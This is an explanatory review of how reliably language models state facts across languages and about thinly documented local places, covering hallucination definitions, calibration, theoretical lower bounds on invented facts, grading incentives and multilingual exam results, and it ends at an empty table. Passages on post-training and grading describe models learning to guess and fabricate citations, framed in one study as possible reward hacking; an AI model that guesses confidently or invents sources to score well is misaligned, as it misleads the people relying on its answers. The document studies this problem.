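# Factual reliability of language models across languages and in local contexts with little documentation

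## What counts as a reliable answer, and why language and place matter

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write new text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. These models write fluently in dozens of languages, and people use them to look up dates, names, rules and opening hours. A model's factual reliability is how often its statements of fact are true and how well it signals that it has no basis for an answer. Both can change with the language of the question. They can also change with the place the question is about, because training text covers some places heavily and others hardly at all.

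### One question in four wordings

Take an invented case. Tsing Shek (青石) is a small district of Hong Kong whose public library opened in March 1987. The date appears in the Chinese minutes of a district meeting and on a plaque by the door, and nowhere in English. A town in mainland China happens to share the two characters of the name, and its own library opened in 2003. A Hong Kong resident who wants the opening date could plausibly type any of these:

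| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| English | When did Tsing Shek Public Library open? |
| Standard written Chinese | 青石公共圖書館是甚麼時候啟用的？ |
| Written Cantonese | 青石公共圖書館係幾時開㗎？ |
| Cantonese mixed with English | 青石 public library 係幾時 open 㗎？ |

The last row is ordinary Hong Kong usage and an example of code-switching, the use of two or more languages within one text or conversation.

The model might reply 1987, which is correct, or decline to give a date. It might reply 1992, a fabricated fact, meaning a specific detail that the model produced without having learned it or received it in a document. Or it might reply 2003, which is true of the library in the mainland town and so is a real fact attached to the wrong place. A grader who has only the reference answer "1987" will mark 1992 and 2003 as equally wrong, though they are different kinds of error. Even a reply of 1987 may be a guess, since a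 model that picks a plausible year for a Hong Kong library will sometimes pick the right one. The four wordings may also lead to different replies.

### False, or unsupported

Researchers call a reply like 1992 a hallucination, but they use the word for two faults. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes output that departs from the source text supplied with the request, whether or not it is true, from output that makes a false claim about the world, whatever the source text contains.

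An answer can easily be true but unsupported by the source the model was given, or supported but false, so you can infer little about the rate of one fault from the rate of the other. Suppose a library opened in 1987, but the user pastes in a leaflet that misprints the year as 1978 and asks the model to answer from it. The answer "1987" is true but unsupported, while "1978" is supported but false. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar case, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998. Hallucination, in the broad sense that covers both faults, is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that the supplied source does not support.

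Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make a case for a narrower meaning of "hallucination". In *HalluLens*, a collection of hallucination tests, they use the word only for output that conflicts with the request or with the model's training text. If the training text ends in September 2023, a model that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is wrong by the end of 2024, but they do not count its outdated answer as a hallucination. They do count a model's description of the book collections at "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. They separate the two because a model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but it needs new information to correct outdated knowledge.

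The distinction seems sound, but it is hard to apply to a place like Tsing Shek. Most developers do not release their training text, so an outsider cannot tell whether a wrong date came from a bad web page or had no source in that text. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about material in Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have seen, or about things that do not exist. The minutes of a district meeting fit neither category, so for facts of that kind, outside testers can usually establish only that a statement is false or that a given source does not support it.

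### Memory, documents and declining to answer

A closed-book test asks the model a question without giving it documents or search, so the answer has to come from the model's parameters, the numerical values that training adjusted. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) distinguish this recall from other abilities that researchers test: staying true to a supplied document, using search, and keeping a long answer accurate throughout.

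Retrieval means finding documents and giving them to the model to answer from. With retrieval, a wrong answer can come from the search or from how the model used the results. If an English search for Tsing Shek returns nothing, or a Chinese search returns a page about the mainland town, the error began with the search. If the search returns the minutes and the model still answers 1992, the error is in how the model used them. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore do much better than the same model in a closed-book test, but it can also do worse if the search returns a page about the wrong town.

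Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is unknown or the evidence is missing. If the minutes were lost and only the plaque recorded the date, no model could have learned the date from text, and abstention would be the only reliable reply. But a model can also abstain too often. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A test of abstention therefore has to count both false abstentions, where the model declines a question it could have answered correctly, and cases where it answers a question it should have declined.

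Whether a model should decline to answer depends on how likely its answer is to be right, so it matters whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to measure calibration in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The tester can ask the model to give a percentage confidence with each answer. If a calibrated model gives 200 answers at 75% confidence, 150 should be correct. Alternatively, the tester can ask the same question 100 times and count how often the most common answer appears. If that answer is 1987 and it appears 30 times, a calibrated model should be right on about 30% of the questions where its most common answer appears that often.

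A model can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little about a subject. This would be true of a model that gives every library date with 10% confidence and gets one in ten right. A model can also be well calibrated on average over a large mixed set of questions but heavily overconfident on the few about small places in Hong Kong, if caution on other questions balances it out.

### A language with little text, a place with few records

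Two kinds of scarcity can stand between a model and the date 1987, and it is easy to run them together.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, regardless of how many people speak it. In *HKCanto-Eval*, a test of Cantonese and of Hong Kong knowledge, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) put the number of Cantonese speakers at more than 85 million but class the language as low-resource because so little good written material exists. The Cantonese Wikipedia, for example, held 137,000 articles and about 40 million characters in the copy that Min, Ng and colleagues (2025) used for training in *CantoNLU*.

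Thin documentation is a property of places, and it occurs in the largest languages too. English has more text online than any other language, and none of it gives the opening date of the Tsing Shek library. Spanish is hardly short of text either, yet the year in which a small Colombian municipality was founded may sit on a handful of pages. (Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about such founding dates in the English-language test from which they drew theirs.)

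The two scarcities can occur separately. Cantonese is a low-resource language, but the year Britain handed Hong Kong to China, 1997, is widely documented, so a wrong answer to a Cantonese question about the handover would suggest that the model has trouble with the language. English is a high-resource language, but the fact about the library is little documented, so a wrong answer to the library question in English would suggest that the model never acquired the fact. If the model gets the library question wrong in written Cantonese, either problem could be the cause, and one reply is not enough to tell which.

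*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a collection of exam questions in 91 languages, includes a workable test for the second kind of scarcity in its four-way classification of regional knowledge. The test is whether major English-language reference sources reliably record a fact, or whether finding it usually takes native-language or specialised regional sources. The handover is a widely documented local fact because it concerns one place and the major English reference works also record it. The library date is a locally documented fact because it is recorded mainly in local-language or specialised regional sources. Romanou and colleagues treat this as a scale with many intermediate points. Because the scale is measured from English, "locally documented" does not mean "rare", and a fact that thousands of Chinese web pages repeat can still count as locally documented.

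### Chinese: variety, script and region

"Chinese" on the label of a test can mean several things, and the library question shows why it matters.

Spoken Chinese is a family of regional varieties. Mandarin is the standard in mainland China and Taiwan. Cantonese is the everyday language of Hong Kong and Macau, and many people in Guangdong and Guangxi in mainland China also speak it. Hokkien is spoken in southeastern China, Taiwan and parts of Southeast Asia. A Mandarin speaker who has never learned Cantonese cannot understand it.

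Most of these speakers write in one shared standard, whose grammar and vocabulary come largely from Mandarin. Children in Hong Kong learn to write it at school and read it aloud with Cantonese pronunciations. Linguists call such a split between formal and everyday language diglossia. This split explains much of the shortage of Cantonese text, because Cantonese speakers write their laws, textbooks and most of their news in the shared standard.

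Written Cantonese records the spoken language and appears mostly in messages, social media and advertising. In Cantonese, the library question uses 係 instead of 是 ("is") and 幾時 instead of 甚麼時候 ("what time"), and adds the particle 㗎 at the end. The grammar also differs. In an example from Min and colleagues, "give you money" becomes "give money you" in Cantonese. Hokkien has no single agreed way of writing, which makes its written record even harder to collect.

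Script is separate from language variety. People in mainland China write in Simplified characters, while those in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan write in Traditional ones, so "library" is 图书馆 in Simplified and 圖書館 in Traditional. Converting the characters doesn't change the language variety or the words. A Cantonese speaker in Guangzhou can type Cantonese in Simplified characters, and a Taiwanese newspaper prints the Mandarin-based standard in Traditional ones.

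Vocabulary also varies by region, even within the formal standard. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "taxi", which is 出租車 in mainland China, 計程車 in Taiwan, and 的士 in Hong Kong and Macau. Different legal, governmental and school systems produce many more such differences. Numbers can differ too. Taiwan's official calendar counts years from 1912, so a Taiwanese document may give 1987 as year 76.

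*Language Tags* (Phillips and Davis, 2009), the internet's standard for labelling text, has separate slots for language, script and region: "zh-Hant" is Chinese in Traditional script with no region given, "zh-Hans-CN" is Chinese in Simplified script as used in mainland China, and "yue-HK" is Cantonese as used in Hong Kong with no script given. Tests of language models are often less exact. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) lists Mandarin in Simplified script, Mandarin in Traditional script and Cantonese as separate language variants, which is more careful than a single entry for "Chinese" but does not separate Taiwan from Hong Kong under Traditional script. This matters for facts because, as Cheng and colleagues note, the existing Traditional-script exam collections test knowledge in the context of Taiwan, so a high score on them is no evidence that a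 model can answer questions about Tsing Shek.

### Three formats of factual test

A multiple-choice test might offer 1979, 1983, 1987 and 1992. Grading is exact and takes little effort, and a tester can translate the same item into many languages and compare the scores. But Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, object that choosing an answer and producing one are separate skills, and that people mostly want language models to produce answers. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, add that blind guessing among four options already scores 25%, that a model can earn credit by eliminating implausible options, and that on ordinary items it can assume the right answer is listed. A model cannot answer with the invented 1985 or the mainland library's 2003 in this format, because neither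 is an option. Multiple choice can therefore show whether a model recognises the right date among alternatives, but it shows very little about what the model would have written without them.

In a short-answer test the model has to supply the date itself, and a grader, usually another language model, compares it with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues use three grades:

- **Correct:** the reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
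- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted:** the reply does not fully give the reference answer and does not contradict it either.

The answer "It opened in 1987, or possibly 1992" is graded incorrect, and "I don't know" is graded not attempted. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same grades for Chinese.

The third grade records when a model abstains, which complicates the scoring. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 40 wrong and leaves 20 unattempted, it is correct on 40% of all questions and 50% of those it attempted. Wei and colleagues combine the two figures in a harmonic mean, here about 44%, but note that below a score of 50%, a model gains by guessing whenever it is at least half sure. Their alternative gives one point for a correct answer, none for an unattempted one and minus *p* for a wrong one.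 With *p* = 9, the total is positive only if more than 90% of the attempted answers are right, which may be closer to what someone relying on a single date needs.

The format works only where a question has one answer that does not change. He and colleagues reject "In what year did Zhu Qizhen ascend to the throne?" because that emperor did so twice, in 1435 and 1457. Local facts often have this problem. A library may admit readers in March, hold its official opening ceremony in June, and move to a new building ten years later. Some replies are also hard to fit into the three grades. Haas and colleagues describe answers in which the model reports that it can find no trace of the person it was asked about. If a model replies that Hong Kong has no Tsing Shek library, a grader could read that as a refusal or as a false statement.

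A long-answer test starts with an open request such as "Tell me about Tsing Shek Public Library" and checks the reply claim by claim. The checker, usually a language model, breaks the reply into atomic facts, which are statements small enough to be true or false on their own. *TriQua* (2026) has the checker use the original question as context and leave out pure advice. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds two steps. One rewrites each claim to stand alone, so that "it opened in 1987" becomes "Tsing Shek Public Library opened in 1987". The other removes statements that can't be verified, such as examples and hypotheticals. The checker then looks for evidence on each remaining claim, and the score is commonly the share of claims that the evidence supports.

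Only this format catches details that nobody asked for, such as the architect, the number of floors, or the dignitary who cut the ribbon. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones, so long answers have to be tested separately. The score needs careful interpretation, because a reply of one safe sentence can reach 100% and because the result depends on the records available to the checker. If the reply makes four claims about the library, and the district minutes confirm the year and the street but contain nothing about the architect or the two floors, the model scores 50%. For a famous museum, a detail missing from every reference work is probably an invention, but the Tsing Shek library may really have two floors even though the minutes don't mention them.

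## Theory: why a model can write well and still invent a rare fact

"Tsing Shek Public Library opened in 1992" is false, but it reads as naturally as the true sentence with 1987. The theory offers one explanation for invented facts at each of two stages of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and answers questions. In this section, hallucination means a false statement about the world.

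### How grammar and facts come apart

Almost every part of the true sentence has support elsewhere in the training text. Millions of sentences put the subject before the verb, and thousands of sentences about libraries follow "opened in" with a month or a year. Only the district minutes support 1987. A model that never saw the minutes can still predict very well what type of word comes next. It will be a year, and if most Hong Kong libraries in the text opened between 1970 and 2010, it will probably be one of those forty. The model spreads its probability over them and, when it writes, picks one. The year comes out of the same process as the word "opened", and nothing in the sentence shows that one had thousands of precedents and the other had none. (How far readers trust such confident wording is a matter for the section on chatbot audits.)

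More training text improves a model's grammar much more than its coverage of rare facts. A new document about football gives the model further practice in grammar but contains nothing about a district library. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, draws an analogy with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labelled photographs. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, no program can learn to predict them, because there is no pattern to find. Similarly, a low-resource language may have enough text for some patterns but not for rare facts. There may be enough Cantonese text for a model to learn where the particle 㗎 goes, but far too little to cover the opening dates of district libraries.

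A base model could write "I don't know" instead of a year, but a model that predicts documents well will seldom do so. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, documents seldom break off to admit ignorance. People who write minutes and brochures, for example, usually have the date in front of them.

### The lower bound from facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala turn this reasoning into a theorem about arbitrary facts, which are facts you can't work out from other facts using a rule or pattern. A person's birthday is one example. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

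They start from the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical tool that uses the number of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Suppose a tiny training set contains ten statements of birthdays: six give Einstein's, two give a film star's, and two local officials have one each. Two of the ten statements give a fact that appears only once, so the estimate is that about 20% of further statements from the same source would give a birthday not yet seen. The estimate counts statements rather than people, so it is 20% even though half of the four people appear only once.

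The argument then runs as follows:

1. Unseen facts make up about 20% of what the source would go on to state.
2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about the same total probability, 20%.
3. Nearly all unseen statements are false, since each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, and the model cannot tell which is which.
4. So nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

In the simplest version, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets of *n* documents:

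hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The result depends on strict assumptions. Each document contains at most one fact, and every fact in the training text is true. The documents are drawn independently from a source that does not change. The model writes without a prompt, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala partly relax this last assumption in other versions. Real training text contains errors, which would normally raise the rate of invented facts, but Kalai and Vempala concede that some other departures from the assumptions, such as several facts per document, might lower it.

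"Calibrated" also has a special meaning here. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in real text. A model that answers "I don't know" about every unseen birthday is badly calibrated in this sense, because real text has dates in those places. It can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense, where confidence matches how often the model is right.

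Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer prompts and to training text that already contains some "I don't know" replies. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half the statements are true and half are random false ones, and a statement is classed as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. For a birthday the model has never seen, sorting is no better than chance, so half the classifications are wrong and the model writes a wrong date nearly every time.

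For arbitrary facts, their bound is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a model miscalibrated in this way could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. The new version is much tighter for birthdays. With 364 wrong answers per person, the falsehood term in the older formula subtracts 82 percentage points, while 2/*E* subtracts about half a point.

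If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, ignoring the small terms. Country capitals appear often, so the share seen only once is near zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate for them. Kalai and Vempala list public meeting notes among the likely sources of facts that appear only once, and the Tsing Shek date is found in such notes.

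### An illustration with two languages

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model's training text contains one million statements of local officials' birthdays in English and one million in a small language. In English, 20% of the statements give a birthday that appears nowhere else in English. In the small language, where fewer newspapers and websites repeat one another, the figure is 60%. The example treats each language as a separate training set and assumes the model is perfectly calibrated on each.

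| | English | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Statements whose fact appears once | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Rough floor on the error rate | 20% | 60% |
| Floor after the correction terms | about 8% | about 48% |

The corrections come to about 12 points at this size and grow as the text shrinks. With 10,000 statements they exceed 90 points, and the theorem guarantees nothing. This limits the theorem's use for low-resource languages, where the statements would be few. The rough floor is still a reasonable estimate there, but it is unproven.

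Now suppose the model can use in one language what it learns in the other. If half of the 600,000 facts that appear only once in the small language also appear in English, only 300,000 remain without a second source, and the rough floor for the small language falls from 60% to 30%. If nothing carries over, the floor stays at 60%, however much English text there is. PolyFact's training experiments, covered in the section on the same fact in two languages, provide some evidence on how much carries over in practice.

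Carry-over from English helps only with facts that appear in English text. It could help with a widely documented local fact, such as the year of the Hong Kong handover, but not with the library date. For that date, the useful carry-over is from Chinese minutes to a question asked in English.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether errors follow the once-seen share. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As they raised the once-seen share from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay below the once-seen share without contradicting the theorem. Hallucination also increased with the once-seen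 share when they gave larger language models extra training on short biographies, but the strength of the relationship varied with the model and the data. The 20% and 60% in the illustration are therefore poor predictions of actual error rates, even if the theory is right about which is higher.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, and this result is a reason to doubt that they always should.

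### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline whenever it has no basis for an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. If a model is 30% confident that the library opened in 1987, answering scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores none. Even a blind guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of being right.

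A penalty changes this. Let *c* be the model's confidence in its best answer and *L* the number of points it loses for a wrong one. Its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*)*L*

and its score for declining is zero. Answering pays when *c* is greater than (1 − *c*)*L*, which rearranges to *c* > *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants the model to answer only above a confidence of *t* sets *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), and solving for *L* gives a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

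For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Confidence | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The penalty of 9 that Wei and colleagues suggested for short-answer tests is the same formula with *t* = 0.9.

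*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the English test by Wei and colleagues. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but with one point off for each error, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When the models were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above that of o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the first run had come from declining questions when unsure.

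They propose that the main tests developers compete on should state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They tried stated penalties on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a model would score by declining every question.

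*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that scoring rewards guessing more clearly on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. Blind guessing raises the expected score when the options are listed, but on an open question it helps only if the model has some signal better than noise. Kalai and colleagues can correctly reply that any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering, which scores zero. But guessing birthdays blind gains only about a quarter of a point per 100 questions, which seems a weak incentive to shape a model's behaviour. For obscure local facts, it may matter more that the model learns a general habit of answering on questions where guessing raises the score substantially, and then applies it elsewhere.

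It is harder to establish whether scoring produces that habit. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate them by experiment. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it, which would be surprising if post-training mainly corrected errors from pretraining. Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, however, the rise was not steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. The results could also arise if the models were simply complying with requests for citations. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring whether fabrication changes too.

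### Is invention inevitable?

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is narrower than the title suggests. Its bound applies to calibrated base models, and a model can avoid it by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense. PhantomBench and similar tests, covered later, try to measure whether real chatbots decline when they should.

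A separate argument comes from the theory of what computers can calculate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves that any computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training text. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that even if a model errs on infinitely many possible inputs, those errors can be extremely rare in use, given enough good data and a suitable training method. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) adds that "I don't know" is not the true answer, but is not simply wrong either. The "statistically negligible" argument seems right for common questions, but it helps little in Tsing Shek, where there isn't enough good data.

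Calibration may matter less than the first theorem suggests. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any model that produces statements outside its training text will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and that more text alone does not prevent this. They also point out that the framework counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text could produce, whether or not it is true. A true detail that the source would never mention, such as the library's two floors, therefore counts as a hallucination.

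Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dispute the condition that all unseen statements are equally likely. They argue that in science some unseen statements are much more plausible than others, so a model that goes beyond its training text will make discoveries as well as errors. In their account, if the plausible candidates each have an even chance of being true, the model can expect one discovery per hallucination. Local facts are often partly predictable in the same way. If a model can narrow the library's opening to ten equally likely years, it can expect one correct guess for every nine wrong ones, which is better than blind chance but too unreliable for someone who needs the date.

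### Why the theory does not predict a gap between languages

The bound is a minimum, and actual error rates can be far higher. For example, models have often invented book and article references, even though authors and publishers repeat real ones so widely that few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. A model might likewise get a widely documented local fact wrong in Cantonese for reasons unrelated to how often the fact appears.

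No one outside the developers can calculate the lower bound on the error rate for a particular language, because that requires counting the facts that appear only once in unreleased training text. Neither Kalai and Vempala nor Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of such facts for any language. The bound is also an average over questions, weighted by how often they occur in training. People in a small town who ask mainly about their own town ask a very different mix of questions, so their error rate could be much higher than the average.

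When models can decline to answer, the one that knows more of a language may well invent more in it. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply reply that it does not know, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge how far to trust its answer.

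## Exam and short-answer tests across languages

The theory gives no error rates for real languages, so we need tests to measure how much worse models do on local facts. The tests in this section are all closed-book; some are multiple-choice exams and others ask for short answers. Only the short-answer tests measure hallucination, which here means a false statement about the world.

### Why translated exams mislead

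The cheapest way to test a model in Thai or Yoruba is to translate an English exam. The usual choice is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which has been translated into 14 languages as MMMLU. Translation leaves the content of the questions unchanged, so a question on US accounting rules still tests knowledge of US accounting when it is asked in Yoruba.

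Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of MMLU requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and 200 annotators marked 28% of them as requiring such knowledge. Among the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and 73.9% of the Western ones required knowledge about the United States. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Annotators marked 68% of humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science and mathematics.

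Model rankings also depended on the choice of questions. Models changed places an average of 5.7 times per language between the ranking on the whole sample and the ranking on culturally sensitive questions alone, compared with 3.4 times for neutral questions alone. Some of that difference is probably noise, since there are far fewer sensitive questions than neutral ones.

One remedy is to delete culturally sensitive questions. *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, drops every question that GPT-4o flagged as sensitive, which was many more than human experts flagged. Removing them makes comparisons between languages fairer, but a test without local questions can't measure a model's local knowledge.

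The other remedy is to write the questions in the language from the start. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian search company Yandex's report on its own language model, shows that this can reverse the ranking of two models. On TriviaQA, an English trivia test, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super scored 89.8% and Yandex's model scored 79.0%. On WikiWebFacts, a set of short questions that Yandex drew from Russian encyclopedias and search queries, Nemotron scored 72.8% and Yandex's model scored 86.5%. Yandex wrote the test and used it while developing the model, so the size of its lead should be discounted somewhat. WikiWebFacts is also less local than its Russian sources suggest, since one question asks which city gave the jalapeño its name.

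### Exam questions from 86 countries

INCLUDE-2.0, which Romanou and colleagues released in November 2026, is the largest test built from local material. It holds more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, taken from school and university exams and from tests for professional certificates and licences, such as driving tests. About 78% of the questions are new, which lowers the chance that a model has already seen them with their answers. Every question has four options and an English translation, so a tester can ask a model the same question in both languages.

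The distinction between widely documented and locally documented facts is part of a scheme with four types:

| Type | What the answer depends on | Example of the subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Nothing local; it is the same everywhere | A law of physics |
| Region-conditional | The rules or institutions of the country | The legal voting age |
| Region-anchored (widely documented local fact) | One place, with a fixed answer that major English reference works record | A country's capital |
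| Region-embedded (locally documented fact) | One place, with a fixed answer found mainly in local-language or specialised sources | The name of a traditional instrument |

The region-conditional type matters most for languages that several countries share. A question in Spanish about the voting age can't be answered without knowing which country is meant. Romanou and colleagues named the country in the instructions for every question, which most people don't do when they ask a chatbot something. A model that would otherwise confuse Tsing Shek in Hong Kong with its namesake on the mainland is therefore less likely to do so on this test.

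OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into types by checking, in a fixed order, whether the answer varies by jurisdiction, whether the question is universal, and whether global reference works are likely to record the answer. It labelled the remaining questions region-embedded. A question about when the Tsing Shek library opened would be in this group, but the instructions list music, cooking, folk customs, specialised terms and minor historical figures as typical cases. Exams rarely include questions about when a district library opened, so scores for this type are indirect evidence about municipal facts.

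GPT-5.5's labels are decent but far from exact. Two people independently sorted 100 of the questions and agreed on 76. GPT-5.5 matched them about 80% of the time on average, and about 90% on the questions where they agreed. Random labelling errors would make the measured gap between the types too small by mixing the two groups. A systematic error could make the gap too large, because GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested. If it tended to label facts it found unfamiliar as "locally documented", that category would contain more questions that it and similar models get wrong.

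### The drop on locally documented facts

All four commercial models, which Romanou and colleagues call frontier models, did worse on locally documented facts than on widely documented ones. The open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, all did worse on them too. The table gives accuracy in the original language, averaged with each language counted equally. Gemma 4-31B was the best open-weight model.

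| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Widely documented | Locally documented | Drop between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.4% | 62.5% | 16.9 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 23.0 |

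The frontier models' scores drop by 14.5 points on average. They score highest on widely documented local facts, higher than on region-agnostic questions, many of which need calculation or reasoning. So local questions are harder for these models when English reference works don't cover the answer, not simply because they concern a particular place.

The questions of each type come from different exams and subjects, and nobody matched them for difficulty, so some of the 14.5-point drop may reflect harder questions rather than thinner documentation. But the drop appears in every model and is large enough that documentation probably explains a good part of it.

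The models are also not the strongest available at the end of 2026, and GPT-5.5 ran at a low reasoning setting. Newer models may well score higher on both types, but these results can't show whether the gap between the two scores has shrunk.

### Correcting for guesses

Lucky guesses inflate all these scores, but a simple formula can correct for them. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy will be

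accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

After correcting for guessing, Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy is (0.864 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 82%, on widely documented facts and (0.752 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 67%, on locally documented facts. The correction widens the gap from 11 points to 15. The share of questions Gemini can answer only by guessing rises from 18% for widely documented facts to 33% for locally documented ones.

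The correction matters even more for weak models, whose scores can't fall much below 25%. Meta's small Llama 3.1-8B drops only 9 points, from 38.4% to 29.5%, which makes it look less sensitive to thin documentation than Gemma 4-31B. After the correction, it scores about 18% on widely documented facts and 6% on locally documented ones, a drop of two-thirds. The open-weight models' average drop of 14.4 points includes several models that had little room to fall.

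These estimates, including the 67%, rest on the simple assumption that a model guesses at random among all four options. If Gemini could always rule out two of them, its guesses would be right half the time, and the formula would become *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1. That would give about 73% for the widely documented facts and 50% for the locally documented ones. If a model has learned something false that leads it to a particular wrong option, the standard formula gives too low a figure.

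No correction to the scores can show what Gemini would have done with the remaining third of the questions in an ordinary conversation. The instructions required one of the letters A to D, and a reply without a recognisable letter scored zero, so "I don't know" would have received the same mark as a wrong choice. As in any multiple-choice test, models also could not invent an answer.

### Asking in the original language or in English

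On the region-specific questions (all except the region-agnostic type), the four frontier models did better in the original language than in the paired English translations, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Nearly all the open-weight models did better in English, by as much as 11 points. The advice to translate a question into English before asking it was reasonable for older models, but it is therefore wrong for these frontier models, at least on average.

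The figures below show the advantage by type, measured as accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English, in percentage points.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Widely documented | Locally documented |
|---|---|---|---|
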